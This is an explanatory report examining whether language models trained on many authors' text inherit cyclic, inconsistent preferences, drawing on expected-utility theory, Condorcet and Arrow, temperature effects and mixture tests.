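# Training on Text from Many Authors as a Source of Incoherent Preferences in Language Models

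## The argument and the ideas it needs

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write by imitating text from millions of people who want different things. Suppose three of these people write about how to cut a country's carbon emissions, and each has a settled ranking of the same three policies: a carbon tax, subsidies for clean energy, and a ban on new coal plants. A model learns from their writing and answers any question about two of the policies as a majority of the three would. Depending on how the rankings differ, the model may pick the tax over the subsidies, the subsidies over the ban, and the ban over the tax. These answers form a cycle, though none of the three authors would give all of them.

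Scholars of voting have known about such circles for centuries. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, apply the idea to language models. They describe a model as a "parliament of thoughts", a collection of perspectives whose weighted sum produces each answer. Goldstein reaches a similar conclusion in an earlier manuscript, *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, from the way these models choose their words. If they are right, a researcher who expects to measure a model's single set of values may be averaging over several.

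### Preferences and what makes them consistent

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* defines preferring one option to another as taking it to be more desirable or more worth choosing. Most philosophers treat a preference as a judgment that explains a person's choices, while many economists treat it as only a pattern in those choices. The economists' definition suits language models better because it leaves open whether a model makes judgments at all. Chawla and colleagues adopt something close to it, saying that a model behaves as if it had preferences, whatever happens inside it. In this report, "the model prefers A to B" means that the model picks A more often when asked many times to choose between them.

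A set of preferences is orderly if it is complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the chooser either prefers one or is indifferent between them. (On the economists' reading, models mostly meet this requirement because a forced choice produces an answer, though they often refuse to choose in hard ethical cases.) Preferences are transitive if a chooser who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A chooser who meets both requirements can rank any finite set of options from best to worst and number them so that better options get higher numbers and tied options get equal ones. Decision theorists call such a numbering a utility function, and have proved that one exists for a finite set of options exactly when the preferences over it are complete and transitive.

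Preferences that form a cycle cannot be represented by giving preferred options higher numbers. The tax would need a higher number than the subsidies, the subsidies a higher number than the ban, and the ban a higher number than the tax, so the tax would need a higher number than itself. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) points out that this holds for both people and AI systems.

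A cycle can also cost money. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines a professor in 1955 who holds a contract for a full professorship at $5,000. The professor would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000, because it pays much more. He would prefer an associate professorship at $5,500 to that, because it carries more prestige for slightly less pay, and for the same reason he would prefer the full professorship to the associate one. A corrupt dean charges $20 for each swap. After three swaps the professor has his original contract back and is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the process.

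A professor who foresaw the whole sequence could stop after the first swap and keep the $6,000 job. Gustafsson answers this objection with rearranged offers in which even a far-sighted chooser pays, at the first step, for something they could have kept for free. The original sequence may be enough to exploit a language model, because if each offer arrives in a new conversation, the model has no record of the earlier offers and no warning of the later ones. But on Gustafsson's account, losing to someone who knows more than you isn't necessarily a sign of irrationality. A model that loses money this way is certainly exploitable, but it is harder to say whether it is also irrational.

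Many choices involve risk, and for these decision theorists add a requirement called independence. Suppose someone prefers the tax to the subsidies, and has to choose between two coin tosses. In one, heads brings the tax. In the other, heads brings the subsidies. Tails brings the ban in both. Since the tails side is the same either way, it should make no difference, and the person should prefer the toss with the tax in it. In general, whoever prefers A to B should also prefer

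*p*A + (1 − *p*)C  to  *p*B + (1 − *p*)C

for any third option C and any probability *p* above zero, where each expression stands for a gamble that gives its first option with probability *p* and C otherwise. (The French economist Maurice Allais devised choices in which many people break this rule without seeming foolish, so philosophers still dispute whether reason demands it.) A further and more technical requirement, continuity, is that no outcome is so terrible that even the tiniest chance of it spoils a gamble.

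In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the central result, the expected-utility theorem. A chooser's preferences over gambles satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence if and only if some utility function *u* exists such that the chooser always favours the gamble with the higher expected utility:

EU = *p*₁*u*(O₁) + *p*₂*u*(O₂) + …

Here O₁, O₂ and so on are the possible outcomes and *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are their probabilities. The numbers now represent more than the order of preference. Suppose someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between a guaranteed holiday in Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, Bangkok must be 3/4. Someone whose choices all fit such a scale is an expected-utility maximiser.

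The theorem is useful for testing machines because it is an "if and only if" result. Andrews (2026) explains in *Revealed Rationality* that a researcher can check the requirements from a model's own answers to invented choice problems, without knowing the right answers. A model that passes behaves as though it had one well-defined objective, but that objective may be terrible, since a model that consistently preferred more suffering to less would also pass. Andrews also recommends fixing a single role for each batch of questions, because it is not clear that answers given in different roles should be consistent with each other. This precaution is important for models that can imitate almost anyone.

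*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of models on all four requirements and found that models that write out their reasoning before answering meet them more often. So the training text cannot be the only thing that determines how consistent a model is.

### How a model arrives at an answer

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In Goldstein's example, the text is "long explanations of AI are", and the model gives 0.4 to "dull", 0.3 to "fascinating" and 0.3 to "irrelevant". The software around the model can always pick the most likely token, here "dull", or it can draw at random according to the probabilities, which gives "dull" four times in ten. A setting called temperature allows behavior between these two. The software adds the chosen token to the text and the model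 predicts again, until the answer is complete.

The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. In pre-training, the model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually followed more probable. Predicting well requires simulating the people in the text as well as learning grammar. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the example of a web forum, where a model has to simulate the participants' goals and writing styles to continue a discussion. They call the characters that a model learns to imitate this way personas. These include real people, fictional characters and AI systems.

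Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers feed the model dialogues between a user and an assistant, and adjust it so that helpful and accurate replies become more likely and harmful ones less likely. Marks and colleagues hold that this mostly selects and refines one of the many personas the model can already imitate. Chawla and colleagues stress that this stage also introduces another group of people, the many annotators who give feedback and may judge the same pair of answers by different values.

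### The four premises

The argument from many authors to inconsistent preferences runs as follows.

1. In pre-training, the model learns the distribution of what its authors would write: which continuations may follow a given text, and how often each does. (Tested in "How a trained model combines its authors".)
2. Its answers therefore combine authors, wherever the text so far leaves open who is writing. (Tested in the same section, and in "An experiment with simulated authors whose views are known".)
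3. Some ways of combining authors produce inconsistent choices even when every author is consistent. (Tested in "Preference cycles from authors who are each consistent", "Choices under risk and over time" and "How the prompt changes which authors the model imitates".)
4. The inconsistency survives prompting and post-training. (Tested in "Whether the choices of current models look like a mixture", "Distinguishing aggregation from copied human biases and other causes", "Prompting the model to take on a persona" and "Training the model into a single assistant character".)

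If all four hold, the preferences of a finished model can be incoherent although nobody whose writing it learned from had incoherent preferences.

The premises are not equally secure. Premise 1 describes what pre-training rewards, and how closely real models match that is an open question. Premise 2 applies only when the prompt leaves the writer's views unclear. If a prompt shows that the writer is, say, a committed opponent of carbon taxes, a good predictor continues as such a person would, and the views of other authors no longer affect the prediction.

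Premise 3 covers two ways a model can end up with circular preferences. In the first, the model keeps each author's weight fixed across questions, and the cycle comes from combining their rankings. In the second, the weights change with the question. For example, the model may give more weight to economists on a question about taxes and to environmental campaigners on one about coal, and so answer each as a different group would. In both cases, the premise says only that *some* combinations of rankings produce cycles. Two rankings that differ only in the order of two neighbouring options never can, however the answers fall, because both place every other option on the same side of that pair. Goldstein therefore goes too far in claiming that a predictor that spreads its probability over enough rankings is guaranteed to have cycles somewhere, and that any two rankings are enough when the software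 draws answers at random. Cycles require particular kinds of disagreement among authors, and how often real authors disagree in those ways is an empirical question.

Premise 4 is the most doubtful. Goldstein treats post-training as irrelevant because a post-trained model still produces probabilities over next words. That is true, but it is also true of a model that puts nearly all its probability on one ranking, and such a model has hardly any circular preferences to exploit. Goldstein partly concedes this elsewhere, allowing that much depends on how uncertain models are about preferences and whether that uncertainty is confined to rankings that largely agree.

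A second concession concerns several questions asked in one conversation. The model's earlier answers are part of the text it continues, and a capable model can keep its later answers consistent with them. Goldstein therefore distinguishes the agent of the model from the agent of the context, and suggests that a single conversation may contain a coherent chooser even if the underlying model is not one. So the prediction of inconsistency applies most directly to questions asked in separate conversations.

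### Noise, several rankings, or no ranking

If a researcher asks a real model about each pair of policies once and gets the circle, that alone shows very little, because the model may have a single ranking and apply it unreliably. Goldstein compares this to an organism that picks its best option with a probability of 95% and otherwise chooses at random, which will also produce a circle now and then. The usual statistical models of preference similarly give every option a fixed score, add a separate random error to each score whenever two options are compared, and pick the option with the higher total. Chawla and colleagues find this assumption throughout earlier work on language models' preferences. With this kind of noise, the option with the higher fixed score wins more than half the time, so the circle disappears if the researcher asks about each pair often enough and counts which policy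 usually wins.

If the circle remains after the answers are counted, the model may be drawing on several rankings, each of them consistent, and using different ones on different occasions. Such a set of rankings, each with a weight, is a mixture, and the four premises lead one to expect it. Each answer then agrees with some ranking, and the circle appears only in the totals. However, a mixture need not produce a circle. If three authors agree on which of three policies is worst, their majority preferences cannot form a circle, so totals without a circle do not show that a model has only one ranking.

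There may also be no ranking behind the individual answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a chooser who compares cars A and B by speed, B and C by safety, and A and C by beauty. A single chooser using this one method can produce a cycle every time. Psychologists similarly explain much of human inconsistency by habits of mind that affect particular comparisons, and a model that imitates people might have copied those habits. Chawla and colleagues list comparison along several dimensions and random errors correlated across options as known rivals to their own explanation.

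A mixture of rankings with fixed weights cannot favor the tax over the subsidies, the subsidies over the ban and the ban over the tax 100% of the time, because each ranking must contradict at least one of those answers. Getting all three answers every time is therefore a useful clue that the model is not using such a mixture, but only if the software samples answers according to the model's own probabilities. If the software always takes the most likely token, an answer with a 60% probability appears every time, and the researcher has to recover the probabilities to distinguish a mixture from a method that itself produces circular preferences.

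## How a trained model combines its authors

Suppose a text begins "The best way to cut emissions is" and gives no clue about who is writing. To predict the next words well, you would have to consider who might have written the opening and what each of those people would write next. If half of such texts come from economists, who recommend a carbon tax 90% of the time, and half from campaigners, who recommend it 30% of the time, the tax should get a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. In general,

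P(answer | prompt) = Σᵢ P(author *i* | prompt) × P(answer | author *i*, prompt)

where the bar means "given" and Σᵢ means adding up over all the authors.

*SoK* (2023), a survey of memorization in language models, contains a version of this formula with one term for each author's writing style. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with a term for each state an author might be in (emotions, beliefs, goals), so a person who changes their mind contributes more than one term. Authors have unequal weights in this sum. Someone who has written a thousand posts about carbon taxes may outweigh hundreds of people who mentioned them once. The weights also change with the prompt, since a different opening makes different writers more likely.

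### Why training leads towards the formula

In pre-training, every token carries a penalty, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to it. Suppose 60% of the texts with a certain opening continue with "tax" and 40% with "subsidies". A model that gives "tax" a probability of *p* then has an average penalty of

−0.6 ln *p* − 0.4 ln(1 − *p*)

which is lowest at *p* = 0.6. The penalty there is about 0.67, against 0.98 for a model that puts 90% on the tax. So training rewards a model for reproducing the split, and punishes it for backing the majority too strongly. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, show that the best possible predictor is exactly the average of its authors if they all carry equal weight, the data are unlimited and the model can fit any function.

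No real network meets those conditions. Most prompts longer than a few words never occur in the training text, so the network has no split to copy and must extrapolate from similar texts. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) makes the weaker assumption that training removes any error the network could easily learn to remove. For example, a model that gives its top answers a probability of 70% but gets only 60% of them right could lower its penalty by giving those answers less probability.

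Researchers sampled many answers to each question from language models and grouped the answers by meaning. In models that had only been pre-trained and answered directly, the share of samples giving the most common answer closely matched how often that answer was correct. The match became unreliable after reinforcement learning to follow instructions, and when models reasoned step by step before answering. The questions had correct answers, so the result concerns accuracy and not the shares of authors who hold an opinion.

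Kang and colleagues come closer to testing premise 1. They had models continue Reddit threads and chatbot conversations in place of a human participant, and compared the results with what people had actually written. On a scale where 1 means that nobody could tell the two sets of text apart statistically, the larger pre-trained models scored 0.95 to 0.97, while their instruction-tuned versions scored much lower. Premise 1 therefore looks roughly right for a model fresh from pre-training, at least for text in bulk. (A later section describes an experiment that checks the shares directly, using simulated authors with known opinions.)

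A toy experiment in *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) bears on premise 2. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles from an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another set, and a third believed both, contradictions included. Each article was a list of ten statements by one unnamed author. Of the articles that the trained network produced, 31% fitted the first kind of author, 33% the second, and 36% only the third. If the network had mixed the beliefs of different authors within articles, the last figure would have been far higher, because only the third kind of author could have written a mixed article. Andreas could also identify the kind of author from the network's internal activity halfway through an article, with 98% accuracy. So the network combined authors across articles but mostly stuck to one within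 each article. Real authors don't fall into three neat groups, though, and a short question reveals much less about its writer than five statements of belief.

### Three ways to read an answer

The same probabilities can yield quite different "preferences", depending on the method used to turn them into an answer. Suppose a model is asked for the right carbon tax per ton and assigns 40% probability to $0, 30% to $50 and 30% to $100.

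Sampling at temperature 1 is like picking an author at random and asking that person. Each new conversation is another random pick, so the share of authors who would give each answer becomes visible only over many conversations.

Taking the most likely answer is like holding a vote. Here the winner is $0, although authors with 60% of the weight want a tax. With two options the winner has a majority of the weight, but with three or more it may have less than half.

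Averaging gives $45, which none of the authors proposed. *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* (2024) explains that the best choice depends on how errors are scored. The likeliest answer is best if only an exact match counts, the mean if the penalty grows with the square of the error, and the median (here $50) if the penalty grows in proportion to the error. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had models judge which of two texts was better and compared the verdicts with human ones. The probability-weighted mean of a model's judgments was more accurate than its likeliest judgment in 92 of 120 comparisons, largely because the two texts often had the same likeliest score.

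Temperature covers the ground between sampling and voting. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, give the standard formula. The software raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

p_τ(A) = p(A)^(1/τ) / [p(A)^(1/τ) + p(B)^(1/τ) + …]

Suppose the model gives the tax a 60% probability and the subsidies 40%. At temperature 0.5 the power is 2, so the tax gets 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or about 69%, and the subsidies get 31%. At 0.1 the split is about 98 to 2, and it approaches 100 to 0 as the temperature approaches 0. The formula is undefined at 0, so the software picks the most likely token instead.

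However, the software applies the formula to one token at a time. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) points out that temperature compares first tokens with no information about the answers they lead to. This can split an answer's support among different openings. If half the tax's supporters would begin "Taxing carbon" and half "A carbon tax", each opening gets 30%, and "Subsidies" is the most likely at 40%. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking for a single letter, A or B, but *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that models favored particular letters and positions on most survey questions. No author's views on climate policy would explain this bias. The formula describes opinions only after researchers swap the labels and average out these effects.

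### Evidence from chess and invented facts

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea that low temperature works like a vote. They trained small models on games from the chess website Lichess, limiting each model to games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game, without being given the board, the rules or anyone's rating. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of difficulty.

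If the model is an average of equally weighted players, sampling at temperature 1 can't beat the best of them, because the expected quality of its moves is the average of theirs. Sampling at a low temperature acts more like a vote, which can beat the best player if the players blunder in different ways and agree more often on good moves. Consistent with this, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500 at a temperature of 0.001, and they beat the players they learned from only at low temperatures. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 never exceeded 1500. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to less diversity among the moves of different players in its training games, which left a vote less to correct.

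However, the chess results do not show that the votes came from different people. Zhang and colleagues also prove that low temperature improves on a single player who knows the best move but sometimes moves at random. A thousand copies of that player would produce the same gain without any disagreement between authors.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented a world of fictional people and places and simulated experts who each had fixed beliefs about it. When each expert was right about only 20% of the facts, a model trained on the writing of 100 of them got over 80% right if it always gave its most likely answer. When its answers were sampled at temperature 1, it did about as well as a single expert. An expert with fixed beliefs doesn't improve by answering repeatedly, so the gain must have come from combining experts. Combining them worked because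 the 20 or so experts who knew a given fact gave the same answer, while the others gave many different wrong answers.

The vote fails if most experts share the same misconception. Abreu and colleagues found that a model can still do well even then if experts write mainly about what they know, because the weights in the formula then favor the experts who know the subject of each question. With enough specialists, models came close to perfect accuracy even though each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts.

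### When there is no right answer

None of this carries over easily to values. In chess, lowering the temperature disproportionately suppresses mistakes. But the 40% who prefer subsidies to a tax may not be mistaken, and lowering the temperature just removes their view. The output at temperature 0 is still something like the result of a vote, but it reflects only which side has more weight, not which is closer to the truth. Opinions also come in clusters (people who agree about taxes tend to agree about other things), so there is no reason to expect disagreements to cancel out as independent errors do.

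Always taking a model's likeliest answer also makes a slight preference look firm. A model that favors one answer 51 to 49 gives that answer every time, until a small change of wording reverses the split and it gives the opposite answer every time. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), a study of political bias in language models, warns that this can make a model look more stable than it is, because the uncertainty reappears as sensitivity to the prompt.

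Reasoning before answering can have a similar effect. Wang and colleagues found that the spread of a model's judgments was always smaller after it wrote an explanation. The formula would predict this, since an explanation narrows down who could be writing. But they used only the most likely explanation each time, and sampling a new one for every answer might restore much of the spread.

### A population of authors or one general standard

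Even if all of this is true, a language model might not contain anything like a population. Learning one general way of evaluating policies, by cost, fairness and so on, may be the most efficient way to predict what millions of people write about them. The model's probabilities would then reflect how close two options are by that standard, not how many authors favor each.

Models learn more than how to imitate each author separately. Abreu and colleagues asked a model questions that required one fact from one expert and a second fact from another, so a pure mixture of those experts would have included no one who could answer. The model got 34% right, compared with 20% for the better of two simple shortcuts.

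In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict numbers from a few examples that followed a hidden linear rule. With few rules in the training data, the network behaved like a weighted mixture of those rules, even on problems that followed none of them. Somewhere between about 16,000 and 33,000 rules, it switched to something close to ridge regression, a general method that also works for new rules. A language model's training text has far more authors than that, but a threshold for linear rules is weak evidence of where one for human values would lie.

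I don't think this supports the idea of a single standard, because ridge regression itself averages over possible rules, including ones that never appeared in training.

By analogy, a language model might average over all the people who could plausibly have written a text, not just those who wrote its training data. The argument about preference cycles requires only that these people disagree in the right ways, but it fails if the general method amounts to one fixed ranking.

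To tell whether a model draws on a population of authors or applies one standard with random errors, a researcher could check whether its answers to different questions are correlated. Suppose a model at temperature 1 happens to answer a question about immigration as a conservative would. If it draws on a population, its next answer in the same conversation, about taxes, should lean conservative too. If it applies one standard with random errors, the first answer should not affect the second.

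In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) ran a related test with 193 questions from the World Values Survey. They prompted a small model, Phi-3, to answer as a member of each of ten groups, such as Germans or conservatives, and compared it with versions of a model trained on text from those groups. Neither method reproduced the correlations between people's answers to different questions. This is evidence that these models don't contain a faithful copy of the human population. But the test used correlations between the average answers of whole groups, so it can't show whether the views expressed in a single conversation are as coherent as one person's.

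Survey experiments also show that a model can estimate how opinions vary in a population without reproducing that variation in its own answers. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), models came much closer to the real spread of a group's answers when asked to state the distribution than when asked for one answer at a time. In *Beyond Averages* (2026), models captured which brands and promotions shoppers preferred but lost most of the variation between shoppers. An accurate estimate of public opinion is therefore weak evidence that a model's own choices are a mixture of those opinions, and researchers have to examine the choices themselves.

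## Preference cycles from authors who are each consistent

If a model contains a mixture of authors with fixed weights, its choices may form a cycle, depending on how the authors disagree and whether the software picks the most likely answer or samples one.

### Condorcet's example

An economist ranks a carbon tax first, subsidies second and a ban on new coal plants third. A solar manufacturer ranks the subsidies first, the ban second and the tax third. A campaigner ranks the ban first, the tax second and the subsidies third.

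| Question | Economist (ABC) | Manufacturer (BCA) | Campaigner (CAB) | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B? | A | B | A | A |
| B or C? | B | B | C | B |
| C or A? | A | C | C | C |

Two of the three authors hold each preference in the cycle. If the three authors have equal weight, the model gives each majority answer a probability of 2/3. Software that always picks the most likely answer therefore produces the whole cycle every time.

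The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described this paradox in 1785. Guilbaud (1952), in *Theories of the General Interest and the Logical Problem of Aggregation*, explains how it arises. A consistent person's three answers depend on each other, but majority rule counts each question separately, so the three results can be inconsistent. When they are, no one belongs to all three majorities. Guilbaud compares this to averaging right triangles. Averaging each side over four right triangles of different shapes can give sides of 7.5, 12 and 15, which do not make a right triangle.

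The cycle can also arise from less neat opinions. In an example that Guilbaud adapts from Condorcet, 23 voters rank the options ABC, 17 rank them BCA, 10 CAB, 8 CBA and 2 BAC. A beats B by 33 to 27, B beats C by 42 to 18, and C beats A by 35 to 25.

A cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A can occur only if the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB together hold more than half the weight and no single ranking holds half or more. Each of those three rankings agrees with two links of the cycle, and each of the other three agrees with one. If ABC, BCA and CAB hold a share F of the weight, the support for the three links adds up to 2F + (1 − F), or 1 + F. Each link needs more than half the weight, so the total must exceed 1.5, and F must exceed one half. The limit on single rankings holds because if half the weight were on ABC, for example, C could not get a majority over A.

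### How common such cycles are

Guilbaud counted the possibilities for voters who are equally likely to hold any of the six rankings. Three voters can combine their rankings in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways, and 12 of these give a cycle, which is 1 in 18 or about 5.6%. The figure rises to 7.0% for five voters and 8.4% for 25, and for very many voters it approaches

1 − (3/π) arccos(1/√3) ≈ 8.8%

Kim and Shin (2026), in *Kelly's conjectures on Condorcet winner probabilities for odd electorates*, proved that when an odd number of voters (at least three) rank options at random, the chance that some option beats every other by a majority falls with each added option. Krishnamoorthy, in *Condorcet Winner Probabilities*, shows that with very many voters this chance falls to zero as options are added. In simulations with 25 voters, 8.4% of cases with three options had no such winner, compared with 24.2%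 with five options and 47.5% with ten.

Cycles are more common than these figures suggest, because one option can beat all the others while those others form a cycle among themselves. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved that with at least three voters, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of options grows. They also proved that three of the options in any longer cycle form a cycle themselves, so a researcher can detect whether cycles exist by checking only triples.

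However, random rankings are a poor guide to a language model. With a million such authors, every pair of options would split almost exactly 50–50, so each preference in a cycle would typically win by a fraction of a percentage point. A model's bias toward the letter A over the letter B would easily outweigh these margins. Drawing the weights of the six rankings at random may be more realistic, because the margins then don't shrink as the number of authors grows. Liu and colleagues simulated this and found cycles in about 6% of cases.

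Their theorem also covers opinions that favor some options over others, but it holds for a fixed number of voters. In their model of such opinions, each voter is more likely to rank the more popular of two options above the other. As the number of voters grows and the options stay the same, a majority almost always prefers the more popular option, and the cycles disappear.

Real opinions can also produce cycles more often than random rankings do. Sauermann (2022), in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner*, identifies the distribution of opinion that makes an overall winner least likely, and a winner is much less likely under that distribution than with random rankings. For example, if a population splits evenly among the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, three people drawn from it produce a cycle 2 times in 9, and a very large sample almost always does. So how often cycles occur depends mainly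 on which rankings people hold.

### What prevents cycles

The simplest protection against cycles is for one ranking to have more than half the weight. If that ranking is ABC, then A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, however the remaining weight is distributed.

Opinions that follow a single line also prevent cycles. Suppose people order the three policies from mild to strict as subsidies, the tax, and the ban. Each person has a favorite point on this line and likes a policy less the further it is from that point. Voting theorists call such opinions single-peaked. Nobody with such opinions ranks the tax last, because it lies between the other two.

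That is enough to rule out a cycle. Anyone who prefers the ban to the tax must rank the subsidies last, so if a majority prefers the ban to the tax, at least the same majority prefers the ban to the subsidies. A cycle like the one in Condorcet's example is therefore impossible, and the same reasoning rules out a cycle in the other direction. The manufacturer is the exception in Condorcet's example, since he prefers both the mildest and the strictest policy to the one in between. Reordering the line would not help, because each of the three policies comes last in someone's ranking.

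Something like this seems to hold in politics. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, found that in 536 of 538 American elections where voters ranked the candidates, one candidate beat each of the others by a majority. Only 73.62% of 22,309 online polls had such a winner. Small polls probably explain much of the difference, since ties and accidental cycles are more likely with few voters. On one online voting service, cycles appeared in 17% of polls with at least 10 votes but only 1.2% of those with at least 300.

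A model trained on text from millions of authors is more like the large elections, so majority cycles on familiar political questions should be rare. But a researcher can also ask a model to choose among curing malaria, creating a national park and cutting a tax. People do not usually arrange such options along a single scale, and ten of them form 120 triples in which a cycle could occur.

### Why Arrow's theorem is only background

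Discussions of group preferences often turn to a theorem that the American economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. It concerns rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into one group ranking. Arrow proved that no rule can do this for every possible set of rankings and also meet three conditions:

- If everyone prefers A to B, the group prefers A to B.
- The group's order of A and B depends only on how people order those two.
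- No one person's ranking always prevails.

(Theorists call the second condition "independence of irrelevant alternatives". It has nothing to do with the independence requirement for gambles.)

The argument about language models does not need Arrow's theorem, because one set of opinions that produces a cycle is enough to prove premise 3. Condorcet gave such a set for majority voting, which is close to what a model does when the software takes its most likely answer. Arrow's theorem covers every possible rule, including many that no model follows. It also shows only that each rule fails for at least one set of opinions, not how often real authors hold such opinions.

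The theorem does help explain how a model might avoid cycles. Jean-Charles de Borda, a contemporary of Condorcet, proposed adding up the positions that voters give each candidate and electing the one with the lowest total. These totals can tie, as they do for all three policies in Condorcet's example, but they can't form a cycle because they are numbers. Borda's method violates Arrow's second condition, because the result for A and B depends on where people place C. A model that had learned one average score for each policy would avoid cycles in the same way. But as Liu and colleagues point out, no such score can match majorities that form a cycle, so training a model to maximize one must override some of those majorities.

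### Sampled answers and the triangle inequality

At temperature 1, the model in Condorcet's example picks A over B in two-thirds of conversations, B over C in two-thirds, and C over A in two-thirds, so the cycle appears only in its majority choices. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) describes a person who chooses this way. A doctoral student meets his adviser three times a week and always offers her two places to choose from, out of an alumni center, a library and a coffee shop. She always picks the one nearer to where she has been teaching. She teaches next to a different one of the three each day, so her choices over many weeks form a cycle with two-thirds majorities. Her ranking on any one day is still transitive, because she ranks the places by distance.

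A second adviser picks the first place over the second 90% of the time, the second over the third 90% of the time, and the first over the third only 70% of the time. Anyone who ranked places by distance and matched the first two rates would pick the first over the third at least 80% of the time, however often they moved. So this adviser can't be ranking places by distance, even though their choices look far more orderly than the first adviser's.

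The reason is a rule called the triangle inequality. Write P(A over B) for the probability of choosing A when the options are A and B. In a fixed-weight mixture, this is the total weight of the rankings that put A above B. The rule is that

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

To prove it, work out the left side for each ranking separately, writing 1 where the ranking agrees and 0 where it does not.

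| Ranking | A over B | B over C | A over C | First + second − third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ACB | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| BAC | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| BCA | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| CAB | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| CBA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column never exceeds 1, because a ranking that agrees with the first two comparisons must also agree with the third. A mixture is a weighted average of the rows, so its value in that column cannot exceed 1 either. For the second adviser the sum is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, so no mixture fits. The proof depends on using the same weights in all three columns, so the rule need not hold if the question changes the weights.

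Since the model must choose either A or C, P(A over C) is 1 − P(C over A). Substituting this gives a form that is easier to apply to cycles:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2

Each ranking can agree with at most two links of the cycle, so the probabilities of the three links add up to at most 2. If all three links have the same probability *p*, then 3*p* ≤ 2, and *p* is at most 2/3. Condorcet's example is the only mixture that reaches this limit, because the three probabilities add up to 2 only if all the weight is on ABC, BCA and CAB, and are equal only if those rankings have equal weight. In an uneven cycle, some links can be stronger than 2/3 (90%, 55% and 55% is possible), but the weakest link cannot.

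The mixture test checks the triangle inequality for every triple of options, in every order. Regenwetter and colleagues note that for up to five options, probabilities pass the test exactly when some mixture of rankings could produce them. With six or more options, a model's probabilities could pass even if no mixture of rankings could produce them.

A failure is much more informative than a pass. A model that answered every question by flipping a coin would pass, since 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 is well below 1. A model with one fixed score for each option and a random error added to each score would also pass, because every set of errors puts the options in some order. Passing therefore shows only that a mixture of authors could have produced the choices.

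### The effect of sharpening

The mixture test applies to the model's probabilities at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature can make a perfectly good mixture fail. By the temperature formula, a probability of 2/3 at temperature 0.5 becomes

(2/3)² / [(2/3)² + (1/3)²] = 4/5

The three probabilities in Condorcet's cycle now add up to 2.4, which is over the limit of 2, although every author is as consistent as before. At temperature 0 they add up to 3. This happens because temperature changes each pair of probabilities separately. The sharpened probabilities no longer represent shares of authors, so the limit of 2 need not hold.

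Cycles at the 2/3 limit exceed it as soon as the temperature drops below 1. Weaker cycles stay within it at somewhat lower temperatures. If every link in a cycle has probability *p* at temperature 1, the cycle exceeds the limit at temperatures below ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] / ln 2, which is about 0.58 for 60% majorities and 0.29 for 55% majorities.

Sharpening can also make a mixture fail the test when there is no majority cycle. Suppose ABC has 60% of the weight, and BCA and CAB have 20% each. The model then picks A over B 80% of the time, B over C 80% of the time and A over C 60% of the time. The majorities follow ABC, and the mixture test gives 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.6 = 1, which just passes. At temperature 0.5 the probabilities become about 0.94, 0.94 and 0.69, and the sum is 1.19. The mixture fails at every temperature between 0 and 1, but passes at 0 because the model then answers as an ABC author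 would.

High temperatures have the opposite effect. When Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) raised the temperature of 20 language models from 0.2 to 2.0 in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, the average number of passes on the mixture test rose from 25.2 to 28.1 out of 30. They attribute the increase to the probabilities moving closer to 50%, not to better preferences.

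Using the model's probabilities at temperature 1 avoids these distortions, unless post-training has already sharpened those probabilities. No temperature setting reliably reverses that sharpening, because training may have sharpened some answers more than others. The model can then fail the mixture test even if every author is consistent.

### Strong stochastic transitivity

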